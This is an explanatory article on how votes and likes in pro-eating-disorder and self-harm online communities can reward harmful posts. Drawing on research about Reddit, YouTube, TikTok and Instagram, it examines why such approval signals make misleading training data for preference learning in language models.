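# Community approval that rewards harm, and what it means for preference learning

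## What are pro-eating-disorder and self-harm communities, and how do they show approval?

Pro-eating-disorder (pro-ED) communities are online groups that present an eating disorder as a lifestyle to maintain. Those that promote anorexia are called "pro-ana". Similar groups exist for people who injure themselves. Most of these groups meet on ordinary social platforms, where members can vote on, like, repost or reply to posts, and the platform records these responses. Developers of language models can use the records as evidence of which answers people prefer. In some of these communities, however, posts that encourage illness can get more votes, likes or comments than posts that discourage it.

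In a hypothetical but typical case, a member of an eating disorder forum writes that she is getting worse and that her family wants her to see a doctor. One reply urges her to go. Another tells her that outsiders never understand, that she need not change anything until she feels ready, and that the forum will support her either way. By morning the comforting reply has the most votes, though everyone who voted for it may have meant her no harm. A clinician would least want her to see that reply, because it gives her a reason to put off treatment and comes from people she trusts.

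A researcher who works with eating disorder patients wrote in The Next Web (2019) that members of pro-ana sites assured one another of support whether they got worse, stayed the same or recovered. Many said they had been lonely for years before they found the sites.

### The illnesses and the communities

Eating disorders, such as anorexia, bulimia and binge eating disorder, are mental illnesses that involve obsessive thoughts and unhealthy behaviour around food, eating and body size. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 million people in the United States have an eating disorder and that these disorders cause more than 10,000 deaths a year, which puts them among the deadliest mental illnesses.

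Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately damaging one's own body without intending to die. *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* (Sukhija, Mancinelli et al., 2025) reports that it commonly starts between the ages of 11 and 15 and peaks between 15 and 17. Some people do it to relieve tension, others to feel something or to make their distress visible. "Self-harm" is a looser term. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* (Picardo, McKenzie et al., 2020) uses it for intentional self-injury with or without suicidal intent, and notes that researchers who look only at posts cannot confirm what the poster intended. Readers affected by any of these problems can turn to a doctor, an eating disorder charity or a local crisis line.

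Definitions of pro-ED communities are usually based on the content's purpose. Bodywhys, an eating disorder charity, defines them in *Regulation of Harmful Content on Online Platforms* (2019) as sites that maintain, promote and encourage disordered eating, typically without professional supervision. *Profiling Commenters on Mental Health–Related Online Forums* (McCaig, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) adds the criterion that pro-ED content shows no desire to recover, whereas recovery content supports treatment or getting better, or opposes pro-ED content. The absence of professionals does little to distinguish the two. *Pro-ana versus Pro-recovery*, a comparison of Twitter and Tumblr posts, found that recovery content also came mostly from other users and seldom from charities or health organisations.

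Many people fit neither description. They want to talk about living with an eating disorder but may not yet want to give it up. Jezebel's *The Evolution of Online Eating Disorder Communities From Tumblr to Twitter Meme* describes Twitter users who state in their profiles that they do not promote eating disorders and only want somewhere to complain about their own. Openly pro-ana groups also offer this kind of support. Lerman and colleagues note that members find empathy and a place to vent there, while some compete to lose weight. How much the two sides mix depends partly on the platform. In *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing*, Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues (2012) found that pro-anorexia and pro-recovery users on Flickr interacted mostly with their own side.

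Self-harm communities are even harder to classify by their stated aims. Sukhija and colleagues studied the two most popular on Reddit, which had more than 156,000 and 78,500 members. Both forbid members to glorify self-harm or encourage it in others. The larger forum has more moderators and formal rules, which also bar detailed instructions. The founders of the smaller one wanted to let people who self-harm speak more freely, and its moderators enforce their rules far more leniently.

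A written rule against encouragement does not determine how a forum affects its members. Most of the adolescents in the interview study *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* had visited online communities when their mental health was especially bad. They said that learning they were not alone helped, but that the communities often made their self-injury worse. In *Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm*, participants recalled a sense of competition in peer support groups over who could hurt themselves more severely. These are small qualitative studies based on people's recollections, so they cannot show how common the experience is. Sukhija and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users of such communities injured themselves less over time.

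### The dispute over r/proED

The ban of r/proED, a Reddit forum with about 32,000 subscribers, shows how people can disagree about where support ends and promotion begins. Reddit's administrators banned it on 15 November 2018 for content that encouraged physical harm, as Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer (2021) record in *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss*. The same day, members of Reddit's eating disorder forums started a petition, *Bring back our Eating Disorder communities!*, against the removal of two of the largest forums. "We do NOT promote eating disorders," they wrote. They called the "pro" label outdated, said they welcomed anyone who wanted to recover, and complained that Reddit had not taken the time to understand them.

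Both sides could find support in the forum's content. Feldhege and colleagues describe advice on extreme weight loss and images meant to inspire it, alongside social support and conversations about treatment. Talk of recovery was comparatively scarce. McCaig and colleagues report that from May 2015 to January 2018, 10% of r/proED's threads contained the word "recovery" or a close variant, compared with 50% in the forum r/EatingDisorders. An undated project page, *Eating Disorders Subreddits*, compares r/proED with three sister forums and reports that words such as "treatment", "recovery" and "healthy" were among the strongest signs that a post came from one of the other forums. The researchers thought the lack of such words perhaps made r/proED more harmful than the others, but said they had not examined the posts closely enough for a firm conclusion.

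That caution seems right, because a word count doesn't show whether a member longs to recover or scorns the idea, and not mentioning treatment is not the same as urging people to stay ill. Still, a newcomer would have seen recovery mentioned much less often in r/proED than in r/EatingDisorders.

*A content analysis of an online pro-eating disorder community on Reddit* (2018) found that 92 of 115 replies gave the original poster esteem or emotional support. A member could cite that figure as proof that the community was caring, but the researchers saw "reinforcing dialogue" that somebody ought to counteract. The two sides could agree on what the replies said and still disagree about whether comforting someone who is getting sicker, without asking her to stop, amounts to encouraging her. Since r/proED had some posts that fit each description, it makes more sense to judge individual posts and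 replies, which are also what users vote on, than to judge the whole forum.

### What the platforms record

An approval signal is a recorded act that others read as liking or acceptance, such as an upvote, a like, a favourite or a thumbs-up. Engagement is broader and includes any recorded interaction, such as a view, watch time, a comment or a share, whether or not the person approves. Reddit's content policy describes votes as one of the things that shape a community's culture, along with the rules that moderators enforce.

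| Signal | What it can mean | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | Agreement, liking, sympathy, or a wish that others see the post | Which of these the voter had in mind, or how strongly |
| Like or favourite | Pleasure, acknowledgement, friendship with the author, or a bookmark | That the reader is glad about what the post describes |
| Comment | Interest, concern, advice or objection | Approval, unless someone reads the words |
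| Repost | A wish to spread the post, to mock it or to warn about it | That the person reposting agrees |
| Survival of a post | Moderators and members let it stand | That anyone liked it, or that a moderator ever saw it |

There is some experimental evidence that upvotes are ambiguous. Lu (2026), in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, showed 180 people a Reddit-style request for advice about a family conflict and one of four versions of a reply. Of the 147 who upvoted the reply, 56 did so because they agreed with the advice, 47 because they thought it valuable and 39 because they liked it. One upvoter called it "comforting but not that helpful". Abstaining was also ambiguous. Some of the 22 who abstained thought the advice was poor, and some felt it would be harsh to rate a well-meant reply with an icon. If a forum's members behave like this, its votes will understate their disapproval.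 Lu tested a single topic on first-language English speakers, so the proportions may well differ in an eating disorder forum, where politeness towards a distressed stranger could matter more.

Likes depend on the relationship as well as on the post. An article in The Conversation points out that when a friend announces on social media that he has the flu, the people who like the news are not necessarily pleased that he is ill. *One Click, Many Meanings* (2016) concluded from interviews and focus groups that such clicks may indicate as much about the tie between sender and receiver as about the content. The philosopher Lucy McDonald, in *Please Like This Paper*, calls the like a "phatic gesture", meaning one that acknowledges a speaker, much as a nod does. But in *How Affective Is a "like"?*, a survey of 323 American adults, people perceived likes, favourites and upvotes as social support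 even though the clicks carried no particular message. Someone who writes that she is getting worse and receives fifty upvotes may therefore feel that fifty people support her, whatever they intended.

### Attention, approval, judgement and welfare

Attention, approval, considered judgement and welfare are separate things, though it is easy to assume that a post was good for people because they responded to it. Attention means that people looked at a post, lingered over it or answered it. Approval is a favourable reaction, often a quick one. A considered judgement is the opinion someone reaches after reading the whole post and thinking about what it could lead to. Welfare is how a person's health and life actually go.

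Attention can grow without approval. Picardo and colleagues review a study of German Instagram posts in which pictures of more severe injuries drew more comments, but most of the comments were neutral or empathetic. Counting them all as approval would have been a mistake. Platforms also create some of the attention through the order in which they show posts. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged the activity of 309 Reddit users for a year and found them about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Votes help to decide that order, so a post that happens to get early votes can attract more. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested this by casting votes at random. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that across 93,019 posts, a single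 random vote had a large effect on the final score.

People often approve of content without judging it carefully. The volunteers in Glenski and colleagues' study rated 73% of the posts they voted on without first opening the post or its comments. Votes on replies may be better informed, because people first see posts as headlines in a list but can usually read replies in full. Even so, people who read a reply may not assess it coolly. In Lu's experiment, opening a reply with a compliment made readers rate its author as warmer than when they saw only the advice, but it did not make them significantly more likely to think the advice would solve the problem. Including both a compliment and some personal background made readers more willing to follow the advice, but again they did not rate it as significantly more effective.

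Even sincere, considered approval can diverge from welfare. The petitioners had thought about their forums and believed the forums did good. Feldhege and colleagues followed 1,170 members of r/proED over 15 months, using the weights members displayed beside their usernames. On average, members lost weight, including those who were already underweight, and those who posted and commented most lost more. The weights were self-reported, and the study had no comparison group outside the forum. People whose illness was getting worse may also have posted more because of it, so the study cannot establish that the forum caused the weight loss. It does show that members' health can decline while a community is busy and valued, and vote counts would not show that decline.

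### Preference learning

Preference learning trains a language model towards answers that people chose, or are assumed to have chosen, over others. Usually, people see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer people would pick, and scores new answers. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Both methods train the language model on people's choices, but not on how those people fared afterwards unless someone also collects that information.

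Hiring people to choose between replies is expensive, and in a community of sick people it can be ethically awkward. Developers can instead use choices that a community has already made. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) use what they call acceptance, meaning the replies that a community engages with and allows to persist. They apply the method to communities that include eating disorder support spaces. They warn that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent, and that it reflects the values of the members most able or willing to take part.

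## Do votes and likes favour the dangerous posts?

Sometimes they do, but the studies conflict. Four of them compare approval of pro-ED videos with approval of videos about recovery or the harm eating disorders do. One found that viewers favoured the pro-ED videos, one found that they strongly favoured the others, and two found no reliable difference. For self-harm, researchers have mostly counted comments, which measure attention better than they measure approval.

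The conflict matters for any method that learns from what a community accepts, as Gerard and Volkova's does. Votes might make fairly safe training data when members mostly approve of recovery content, but if members prefer encouragement to stay ill, a model trained on their votes is likely to learn to give that encouragement.

### Two YouTube studies with opposite results

For *Misleading Health-Related Information Promoted Through Video-Based Social Media* (2013), Syed-Abdul, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues searched YouTube in October 2011 for videos about anorexia. Three doctors watched 140 of the results, most of them chosen because they had the most views. They classed 41 as pro-anorexia and 78 as informative, meaning they explained what anorexia does to the body or how to recover from it. The other 21 were unrelated to eating behaviour.

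The researchers then compared the 20 most-viewed videos of each kind. Viewers could favourite a video, which saved it to a list on their account. The odds that a view led to a favourite were 3.4 times as high for the pro-anorexia videos.

That ratio is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 3.32 to 3.43 suggests. The interval is narrow because the calculation treats 61 million views as independent events, but those views belong to just 40 videos, and a few unusually popular ones could account for much of the difference. The doctors also agreed only moderately on how to classify the videos. They could not reach a majority on ten of them, so three other reviewers watched those together and settled the classification.

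Oksanen, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *Pro-Anorexia and Anti-Pro-Anorexia Videos on YouTube*, collected their data three years later and found the reverse. From 50 popular channels, half pro-anorexia and half opposed to it, they gathered 395 videos about anorexia that had at least one comment. Of these, 133 were pro-anorexia and 262 were recovery content, which the researchers call "anti-pro-anorexia". After adjustment for views, time online and several other factors, an anti-pro-anorexia video had 181 likes, compared with 31 for a pro-anorexia video. Both kinds had about seven dislikes per video.

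The comments showed the same pattern, but weakly. Software that scores the emotional tone of text gave comments on the anti-pro-anorexia videos an average of 2.15 for positive feeling, on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.02 for comments on the others. In a test on 1,000 comments, the software's positive score exactly matched the human raters' less than half the time, so this small gap adds little to the evidence from likes.

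### How the measure changes the ranking

Syed-Abdul and colleagues divided favourites by views, while Oksanen and colleagues counted likes per video. The choice of measure can reverse a result, as it does with the first study's figures. Its 20 pro-anorexia videos had 9.51 million views, 24,462 favourites, 12,560 likes and 2,649 dislikes. Its 20 informative videos had 51.62 million views, 39,424 favourites, 40,332 likes and 5,154 dislikes. The table gives six measures of approval calculated from those numbers.

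| Measure | Pro-anorexia | Informative | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total favourites | 24,462 | 39,424 | Informative |
| Total likes | 12,560 | 40,332 | Informative |
| Favourites per view | 0.26% | 0.08% | Pro-anorexia |
| Likes per view | 0.13% | 0.08% | Pro-anorexia |
| Likes minus dislikes, per view | 0.10% | 0.07% | Pro-anorexia |
| Likes as a share of likes and dislikes | 82.6% | 88.7% | Informative |

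The informative videos have higher totals because people watched them more than five times as often. Per view, the pro-anorexia videos drew more reactions of every kind, including dislikes. For every 10,000 views, they collected about 26 favourites, 13 likes and 3 dislikes, while the informative videos collected about 8 favourites, 8 likes and 1 dislike. Viewers of the pro-anorexia videos clicked "like" 1.7 times as often as viewers of the informative videos and "dislike" 2.8 times as often, which is why the pro-anorexia videos have the lower share of likes.

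All six measures are legitimate, but they measure different things. Sorting these videos by total likes would put the informative ones at the top. Likes per view indicates roughly how likely a viewer was to approve, since one person can watch the same video many times. The share of likes describes only the people who voted, and there were fewer than two votes per thousand views for either kind of video. A developer who turned these records into training data could label either set as the preferred one, depending on the measure used.

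Still, the choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict, because the anti-pro-anorexia videos in Oksanen and colleagues' sample also received more likes per view. They averaged 179 likes on 18,399 views, or about 0.97%, while the pro-anorexia videos averaged 34 likes on 10,189 views, or about 0.33%. These rates are a useful check because the published adjustment changed the raw averages very little. The researchers report a separate statistical model for each kind of video, so the adjustment may not have compared the two kinds at equal view counts.

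### What the researchers compared, and who responded

Viewers responded fairly similarly to the pro-anorexia videos in the two studies. In both samples, about 82% of the people who voted on them clicked "like". Their likes per view were 2.5 times as high in the later study, but the comparison videos' likes per view were about 12 times as high. Most of the reversal therefore comes from the comparison videos each team chose.

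Those videos differed greatly between the two studies. Syed-Abdul and colleagues note that news agencies had produced the most popular informative videos, some of them reports about celebrities with anorexia. The 20 in the comparison averaged 2.6 million views, and many viewers may have had only a passing interest in the subject. The sample used by Oksanen and colleagues included no official organisations. Its most popular videos came from individuals, who often talked to the camera about their views on anorexia, and some of them had thousands of subscribers. Somebody who follows a person's recovery from week to week has more reason to click "like" than somebody who watches a news clip once. The first study therefore probably measured, in part, how rarely people click "like" on news videos.

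This also limits what we can conclude about forums from either study. A reply that urges someone to see a doctor may come from a stranger writing in the style of a public health leaflet or from a well-known member. The YouTube results suggest that this difference could greatly affect the reply's votes, but neither study tested this by keeping the message the same and changing the speaker.

The two kinds of video also had different audiences. Of the 7,903 people who commented on the videos in Oksanen and colleagues' sample, only 79, or 1%, commented on both kinds. Pro-anorexia uploaders left only two comments on anti-pro-anorexia videos, and anti-pro-anorexia uploaders left only four on pro-anorexia videos. YouTube does not publish who liked a video, so the overlap among likers is unknown, but it was probably small as well.

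Because the audiences are this separate, each like count reflects the size of a video's own audience and how warmly it responded. The difference between 181 and 31 likes therefore doesn't show that people saw both kinds of video and preferred one. A single anorexia community could have given its pro-anorexia videos all 31 likes without ever liking a recovery video. Preference learning requires data on which of two answers the same people would choose, and these counts don't provide it.

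The audiences may be less separate on newer platforms, where software picks most of what people see. *Blurring the Boundaries* (2026) examined the TikTok videos its participants received over one month. On average, each participant received 5,871 videos, of which 139 were about recovery and 39 were pro-ED. People who received more of one kind also tended to receive more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), and the link stayed strong after the researchers allowed for how much each person used TikTok. These figures describe what people were shown and don't tell us whether people who see both kinds like one more than the other.

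Some of the approval for the harmful videos may have come from children. YouTube gave Syed-Abdul and colleagues viewer information for 15 pro-anorexia videos, and 13- to 17-year-olds were among the three largest age groups for 12 of them. Some of those videos were age-restricted, but the researchers thought teenagers had probably watched them before other users reported them as unsuitable.

Friendships affect comments as well as likes. In *Tied In on TikTok*, Bickham, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied more than 560,000 comments on videos about eating disorders. Most pairs of users exchanged a single comment, but some exchanged hundreds, and pairs who wrote to each other more often tended to be more positive. This pattern was stronger than in a comparison set of videos on other subjects. A video can therefore collect many warm comments because a few friends are talking to each other.

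### TikTok, after moderators have been through

The two TikTok studies found much less of a difference than either YouTube study. For *Assessment of Accuracy, User Engagement, and Themes of Eating Disorder Content*, Lookingbill, Mohammadi and Cai (2023) collected 20 videos from each of ten popular tags in February 2022. They classed 124 videos as supporting recovery, 59 as pro-ED and 17 as opposing pro-ED content. When they shuffled these labels at random 10,000 times, differences as large as the real ones in views, likes, comments and shares each arose by chance about half the time.

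The creator's popularity predicted a video's success much better. Videos did better when their creators had more followers and more likes across all their content, and this relationship did not differ significantly by type of content. The finding is slightly circular, since a creator's total likes include the likes on that video. But follower numbers also predicted views and likes in the second TikTok study, which suggests that a post can collect votes because of who wrote it.

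The second study, *Scrolling to heal or hurt?* (De Marco, Polizzotto and Catellani, 2026), covered 202 Italian videos from April 2024. Its abstract reports that recovery videos received significantly more engagement than pro-anorexia videos that promoted weight loss (p = .003). The support for this is weak, because the results section gives that p-value for a different test, which compared the kinds of message in videos that did and did not celebrate recovery. The section reports no test comparing engagement with recovery and weight-loss videos. The wider comparison, between pro-anorexia and recovery content in general, found no significant difference in engagement.

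The study could easily have missed a real difference. Only 21 of its videos were pro-anorexia, and 13 of those promoted weight loss. More than nine in ten of all the videos received fewer than one comment a day on average. The sample also leaned towards recovery from the start, because most of the 13 tags the researchers searched refer to treatment, recovery or fighting the illness.

The team also left out 58 of the 260 videos it had planned to study, because they could not be downloaded or had no sound. Copyright claims or the owners' privacy settings probably explain some of these. Others may have broken TikTok's rules, and De Marco and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out could have biased the sample towards content that moderators found acceptable. The effect on the result is hard to predict. If users report the most popular harmful videos first, the remaining videos will make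 harmful content look less popular than it was. But if TikTok removes harmful videos within hours, they may not have had time to collect many likes, and leaving them out could make harmful content look more popular.

Moderation has probably made harmful videos rarer in TikTok samples, though the proportion depends heavily on how researchers search. Lookingbill and colleagues deliberately included tags that pro-ED users favour, and 30% of their videos were pro-ED. In Bickham and colleagues' collection of 43,040 videos, which runs to June 2024, a language model classed 22,425 as recovery content and 1,247 (about 3%) as pro-ED. The true share may be lower, because when the researchers checked a sample by hand, a third of the videos that the model had called pro-ED were not.

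Other platforms left more harmful posts up. When Lerman and colleagues searched Twitter for a pro-anorexia term, they got posts that promoted food restriction, while a similar search on TikTok led to mental health resources. In 2.6 million tweets from late 2022 and early 2023, they found content glorifying anorexia spreading in tightly knit groups with few links to other users. Eating disorder content on TikTok and Reddit leaned more towards recovery. So the TikTok studies measured approval for harmful videos that were mild enough, or disguised well enough, to stay up. We can't assume their results hold for a closed group on Twitter, where members see more extreme posts and fewer people are around to object.

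### Self-harm pictures and their comments

Brown, Fischer and colleagues (2017) provide the most detailed figures on self-harm in *Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) on Instagram*, the German study mentioned earlier. Over four weeks in April 2016, they downloaded 32,182 pictures with common German self-injury tags. Of these, 2,826 showed wounds. Most of the accounts that posted them were anonymous, and the users who gave an age were 14.8 years old on average.

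Pictures of wounds drew an average of 4.1 comments from other users, about twice the 2.1 for pictures without wounds. The average was 2.6 for mild wounds, 3.7 for moderate wounds and 10.3 for severe wounds. The number of comments varied a great deal, and some pictures must have had far more than most.

The researchers classified 6,651 of those comments, with only moderate agreement between raters, and found that just 33, or 0.5%, complimented the wound. About half belonged to general discussions that did not address the picture or its author. Another 23.5% were empathetic, 11.6% warned the person or asked them to stop, 6.9% offered help and 6.8% were abusive. Every type became more common as wounds got worse, but warnings rose most steeply. Pictures of severe wounds had about seven times as many warnings as pictures of mild ones, and about three times as many empathetic comments. A system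 that treated comments as approval would rank the worst injuries highest, partly because they drew so many warnings.

Likes would have been a more direct measure. Brown and colleagues counted them but left them out of the analysis because they depended too much on how many followers a user had. The study also compared wound pictures with pictures of other things that carried the same tags, not with recovery posts.

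The researchers also looked for signs of imitation. If one picture of a wound prompted others, such pictures would tend to cluster, and the next would appear sooner after a picture that had drawn many comments. Instead, wound pictures appeared in roughly random order, except when a user posted several pictures of the same injury in a row, and the wait after a much-discussed picture was very slightly longer. This counts against rapid copying, but a teenager might still see how much concern a severe injury attracts and act on it days later. The analysis would also miss someone whose own injuries got worse because of the responses she received.

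Other studies of self-harm content give a mixed picture, and few of them make the comparison that matters most here:

- Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, review a study of 100 YouTube videos about self-harm. Viewers rated them positively and marked them as favourites more than 12,000 times. But about half of the videos were factual or educational in tone, and there was no comparison group of recovery videos.
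- Picardo and colleagues describe a study of 500 Instagram posts about suicide, in which posts that mentioned suicidal thoughts drew more engagement than posts that did not. People may well have been responding to a cry for help.
- Research that Brown and colleagues cite found that self-injury pictures without visible wounds spread more widely than pictures with them. If so, a picture can attract more comments and still travel less far.

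In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues set up accounts that posed as teenagers on the Chinese video platforms Douyin and Kwai, and used a trained classifier to identify videos that could harm young people. On average, harmful videos had half as many likes as harmless ones on Douyin, and 0.89 times as many on Kwai. The number of likes per video partly depends on how many people each platform showed the video to.

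These figures are also weak evidence about self-harm in particular, because deliberate self-injury and extreme body modification made up only 3.8% of the harmful videos and the researchers did not publish a separate like ratio for them. Most comments on these videos were not admiring, and about 21% were negative, one of the highest proportions for any category. However, 3.5% expressed a wish to copy what the video showed, and nearly 10% described the commenter's own experiences. A video that most viewers disapprove of can still have a dangerous effect on a few, and an average would hide that effect.

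### The missing study of Reddit upvotes

All these results concern videos and pictures, but language models learn mainly from text. The most relevant test would be to have clinicians rate how dangerous replies on eating disorder or self-harm forums are, then compare those ratings with the votes each reply received. I have found no study that does this with Reddit upvotes.

The closest study is *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024), which covers about 3.2 million comments on 96,123 posts in 11 Reddit forums about common mental disorders. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to rate each comment from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including relevance, empathy, encouragement and practical suggestions. They then compared each comment's average rating with its upvote rank under the same post.

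Comments that GPT-4 judged better tended to rank higher, but the correlation was only 0.08, so its scores explained less than 1% of the variation in rank. The highest-ranked tenth of comments scored lower on average than the next tenth. The top-ranked comment under a post scored 5.63 on average, while the highest-scoring comment under the same post averaged 7.83.

Timing explains part of this. Early comments got a disproportionate share of the upvotes, even though those posted in the first half hour were worse on average than those posted in the next half hour. Some advantage is inevitable, since more people have a chance to see an early comment. But the advantage was larger than in a simulation by Ye and colleagues, where voters arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already there. Reddit also ranked the older comment first when two had equal votes. When the researchers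 broke those ties at random instead, the top tenth of comments scored higher than the next tenth, as expected if votes tracked quality.

A dangerous reply could therefore reach the top of a thread because it was posted early, even if most members would have preferred a later one. But the study cannot show how often that happens, because GPT-4 did not rate how dangerous the replies were. A warm reply that helps someone put off treatment could score well on empathy, encouragement and relevance, and so be rated as high quality.

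## Why does dangerous content win approval?

People can approve of a dangerous post without wishing anyone harm, often because they want to comfort the person who wrote it. Members who would have objected may have left the group or never seen the post. A platform that promotes whatever holds people's attention can also show a post to so many people that it collects many likes even if only a small share of them approve of it.

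### Comforting the author

*A content analysis of an online pro-eating disorder community on Reddit* describes pro-ED communities as a refuge for people who are ambivalent about treatment. The researchers read four weeks of discussion threads, which contained 125 comments and 115 replies. Worries about eating appeared in 49 of the comments, and worries about body shape in 47. The researchers looked for three kinds of support in the replies: information, practical help, and esteem or emotional support. They found esteem or emotional support in 92 of the replies (80%).

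An upvote can express sympathy as well as agreement, so a reader who feels sorry for a member frightened of eating may upvote that member's comment while disagreeing with it. Sympathy can also affect votes on the replies, since upvoting a kind reply is an easy way to offer support, while upvoting advice to see a doctor may feel like pressuring someone already distressed. A count of supportive replies suggests that most of the replies members could vote for offered comfort, but it can't show whether those replies got more votes than advice did.

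Comments can also praise several things at once. Marchant and colleagues summarise a study of 869 comments on 100 YouTube videos about self-harm. Viewers described their own experiences in 38% of the comments. They admired the quality of the video in 22%, its message in 17% and the person who uploaded it in 15%, and they encouraged that person in 11%. About a third of the comments indicated that the writer still self-injured.

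Brown, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere*, asked young people why they posted pictures of their injuries. They contacted 100 randomly chosen users from their earlier collection of German Instagram posts, and 59 completed an interview by chat. The participants were 16.7 years old on average, and all had injured themselves in the past month. Thirty-six posted their first picture for social reasons, such as finding people like themselves or telling someone what they were going through. Many felt that other Instagram users understood them better than their families or friends did. One wanted someone to notice how badly they needed help, because nobody offline had.

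Of the 59 participants, 32 said that their pictures of injuries drew more attention than their other pictures, 15 saw no difference, 11 did not know, and one thought they drew less. Describing the reactions, 29 mentioned offers of help, 24 harassment, 16 empathy and 5 compliments. Only about 15% of those who received offers of help found the resulting conversations useful, and nobody recalled anyone suggesting professional help.

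A lonely teenager could learn from this that posts about an injury get responses when other posts do not. *Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App* (Kruzan, Whitlock and Bazarova, 2021) cites a study that fits this explanation. People who told others about their self-injury felt more supported, but self-injury was more likely the day after they felt supported. The support may have rewarded the injury, or people may have received the most support during their worst periods, which then continued.

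### Normalisation and competition

Members can also come to see dangerous behaviour as ordinary. For *The influence of online images on self-harm*, Jacob, Evans and Scourfield (2017) interviewed 21 people in Wales aged 16 to 24 who had harmed themselves. One 19-year-old had hidden her self-harm from everyone offline. She then found people online who supported her and thought self-harm was as ordinary as making tea in the morning, and her injuries became more serious.

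Other participants described competition. After seeing pictures of more severe injuries, some felt that they were falling short and tried to match them. One participant posted a picture and received abuse from users who thought the injury too mild. The few who shared their own pictures tended to describe severe injuries, but Jacob and colleagues warn against giving this much weight, because some who only looked at others' pictures had severe injuries too. The researchers also recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed partly at people who listed self-harm as an interest, so their participants may have been unusually involved in these communities.

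The German interviews contain some signs of imitation. Brown and colleagues report that 24 of the 59 participants had followed accounts devoted to self-injury for months before they posted pictures themselves. Only four gave imitation as their main reason for starting.

Both sets of interviews suggest how a group's norms could affect likes, though neither measured them. Once members regard self-harm as ordinary, they have less reason to withhold a like or to warn the person posting. Where more severe self-harm brings status, members can also use a like to acknowledge that someone has gone further than others.

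Members of r/proED displayed their weights beside their usernames, which let readers compare themselves with the people posting. Feldhege and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that pro-ED communities support members only if they follow unhealthy norms. If that is right, a member who starts treatment risks losing approval that a member who gets worse can keep. The high proportion of supportive replies doesn't show whether support was conditional, because it doesn't measure how the forum treated members who were getting better.

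Groups devoted to recovery have some of the same problems. *Users' perceptions of how an unmoderated eating disorder community may benefit* (Jones, Blodgett Salafia and Leonard, 2022) surveyed 29 members of a recovery community on Tumblr. Members wrote about connection, acceptance and encouragement, but also about competition and comparing themselves with others. So requiring members to support recovery would not guarantee that they approve only of helpful posts.

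### Who is left to vote

Votes can also shift because different people are voting. Imagine a forum with 1,000 members, of whom 600 prefer comforting replies and 400 prefer replies that recommend treatment. If everyone votes once for the kind they prefer, the comforting replies get 60% of the votes. Then suppose 200 of the members who prefer treatment advice leave, some because they have recovered and others because they are tired of arguing. The comforting replies now get 75% of the votes, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who saw only the votes might conclude that members had come to like comforting replies more.

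This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the people in the data differ systematically from those left out. People who recover or object seem likely to leave pro-ED groups sooner than others, but the data on r/proED cannot confirm this, because a member who disappeared might have recovered, lost interest, become too ill to post or opened another account. The data do show that of the 1,170 members Feldhege and colleagues followed, only 14 took part from the beginning of the 15 months to the last week before the ban, and that the average member took part for 25 weeks.

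Half of the members who stayed wrote fewer than three posts and comments a week, while the average was almost eight and the most active account wrote more than 750. More active members also tended to lose more weight, so people whose weight was falling faster wrote a disproportionate share of the forum's text. If they also voted more often, their preferences had more influence on the scores, but the study had no voting records to check this.

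Some people also don't vote on posts because they never see them. Lerman and colleagues found tightly knit pro-anorexia groups on Twitter, where an outsider who would have objected to a post was unlikely to come across it. The approval inside such a group may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of how a wider group of people with eating disorders would react.

Members of Reddit's pro-ED forums were less cut off. McCaig and colleagues examined 8,166 people who had commented in r/proED or a related meme forum. About 62% of them also posted in a set of 50 other forums that the researchers identified as popular with this group. The same person could therefore take part in both pro-ED conversations and unrelated ones. Data from the pro-ED forum alone would show only what that person approved of there, and they might vote differently in a forum where other members talked openly about treatment.

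### How ranking makes attention look like preference

Many platforms choose which posts to show by predicting what will keep people interested. TikTok relies heavily on this approach. Its main feed, the "For You" page, shows one short video after another, mostly without requiring users to follow anyone. In *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) list the signals that influence the feed, which include deliberate actions, such as likes, comments, shares and follows, and by-products of watching, such as how long someone stays on a video, whether they replay it and how quickly they swipe away.

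These signals can create a loop:

1. TikTok shows someone a few dieting videos among many others.
2. She watches one to the end, perhaps because it upsets her.
3. The ranking software counts the long viewing time as interest and puts more dieting videos in her feed.
4. Because she now sees more of them, she watches and likes more of them, even if she is no more likely than before to like any particular one.
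5. The extra views and likes raise the predicted interest again, and the feed fills up further.

Suppose she receives 100 dieting videos and 100 recovery videos in a month and likes 5% of each, or five of each kind. She spends longer on the dieting videos, so the next month she receives 400 of them and 100 recovery videos. If she still likes 5% of each, she likes 20 dieting videos and five recovery videos. Her record for that month contains four times as many likes for dieting videos as for recovery videos, although her rate of approval has not changed.

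Dividing likes by views would correct the comparison in this example, but it would not always be enough. The software is also designed to show her the videos she is most likely to respond to, so a high like rate can partly reflect good matching. Many public data sets also give only a post's total likes, without showing how often each person saw it.

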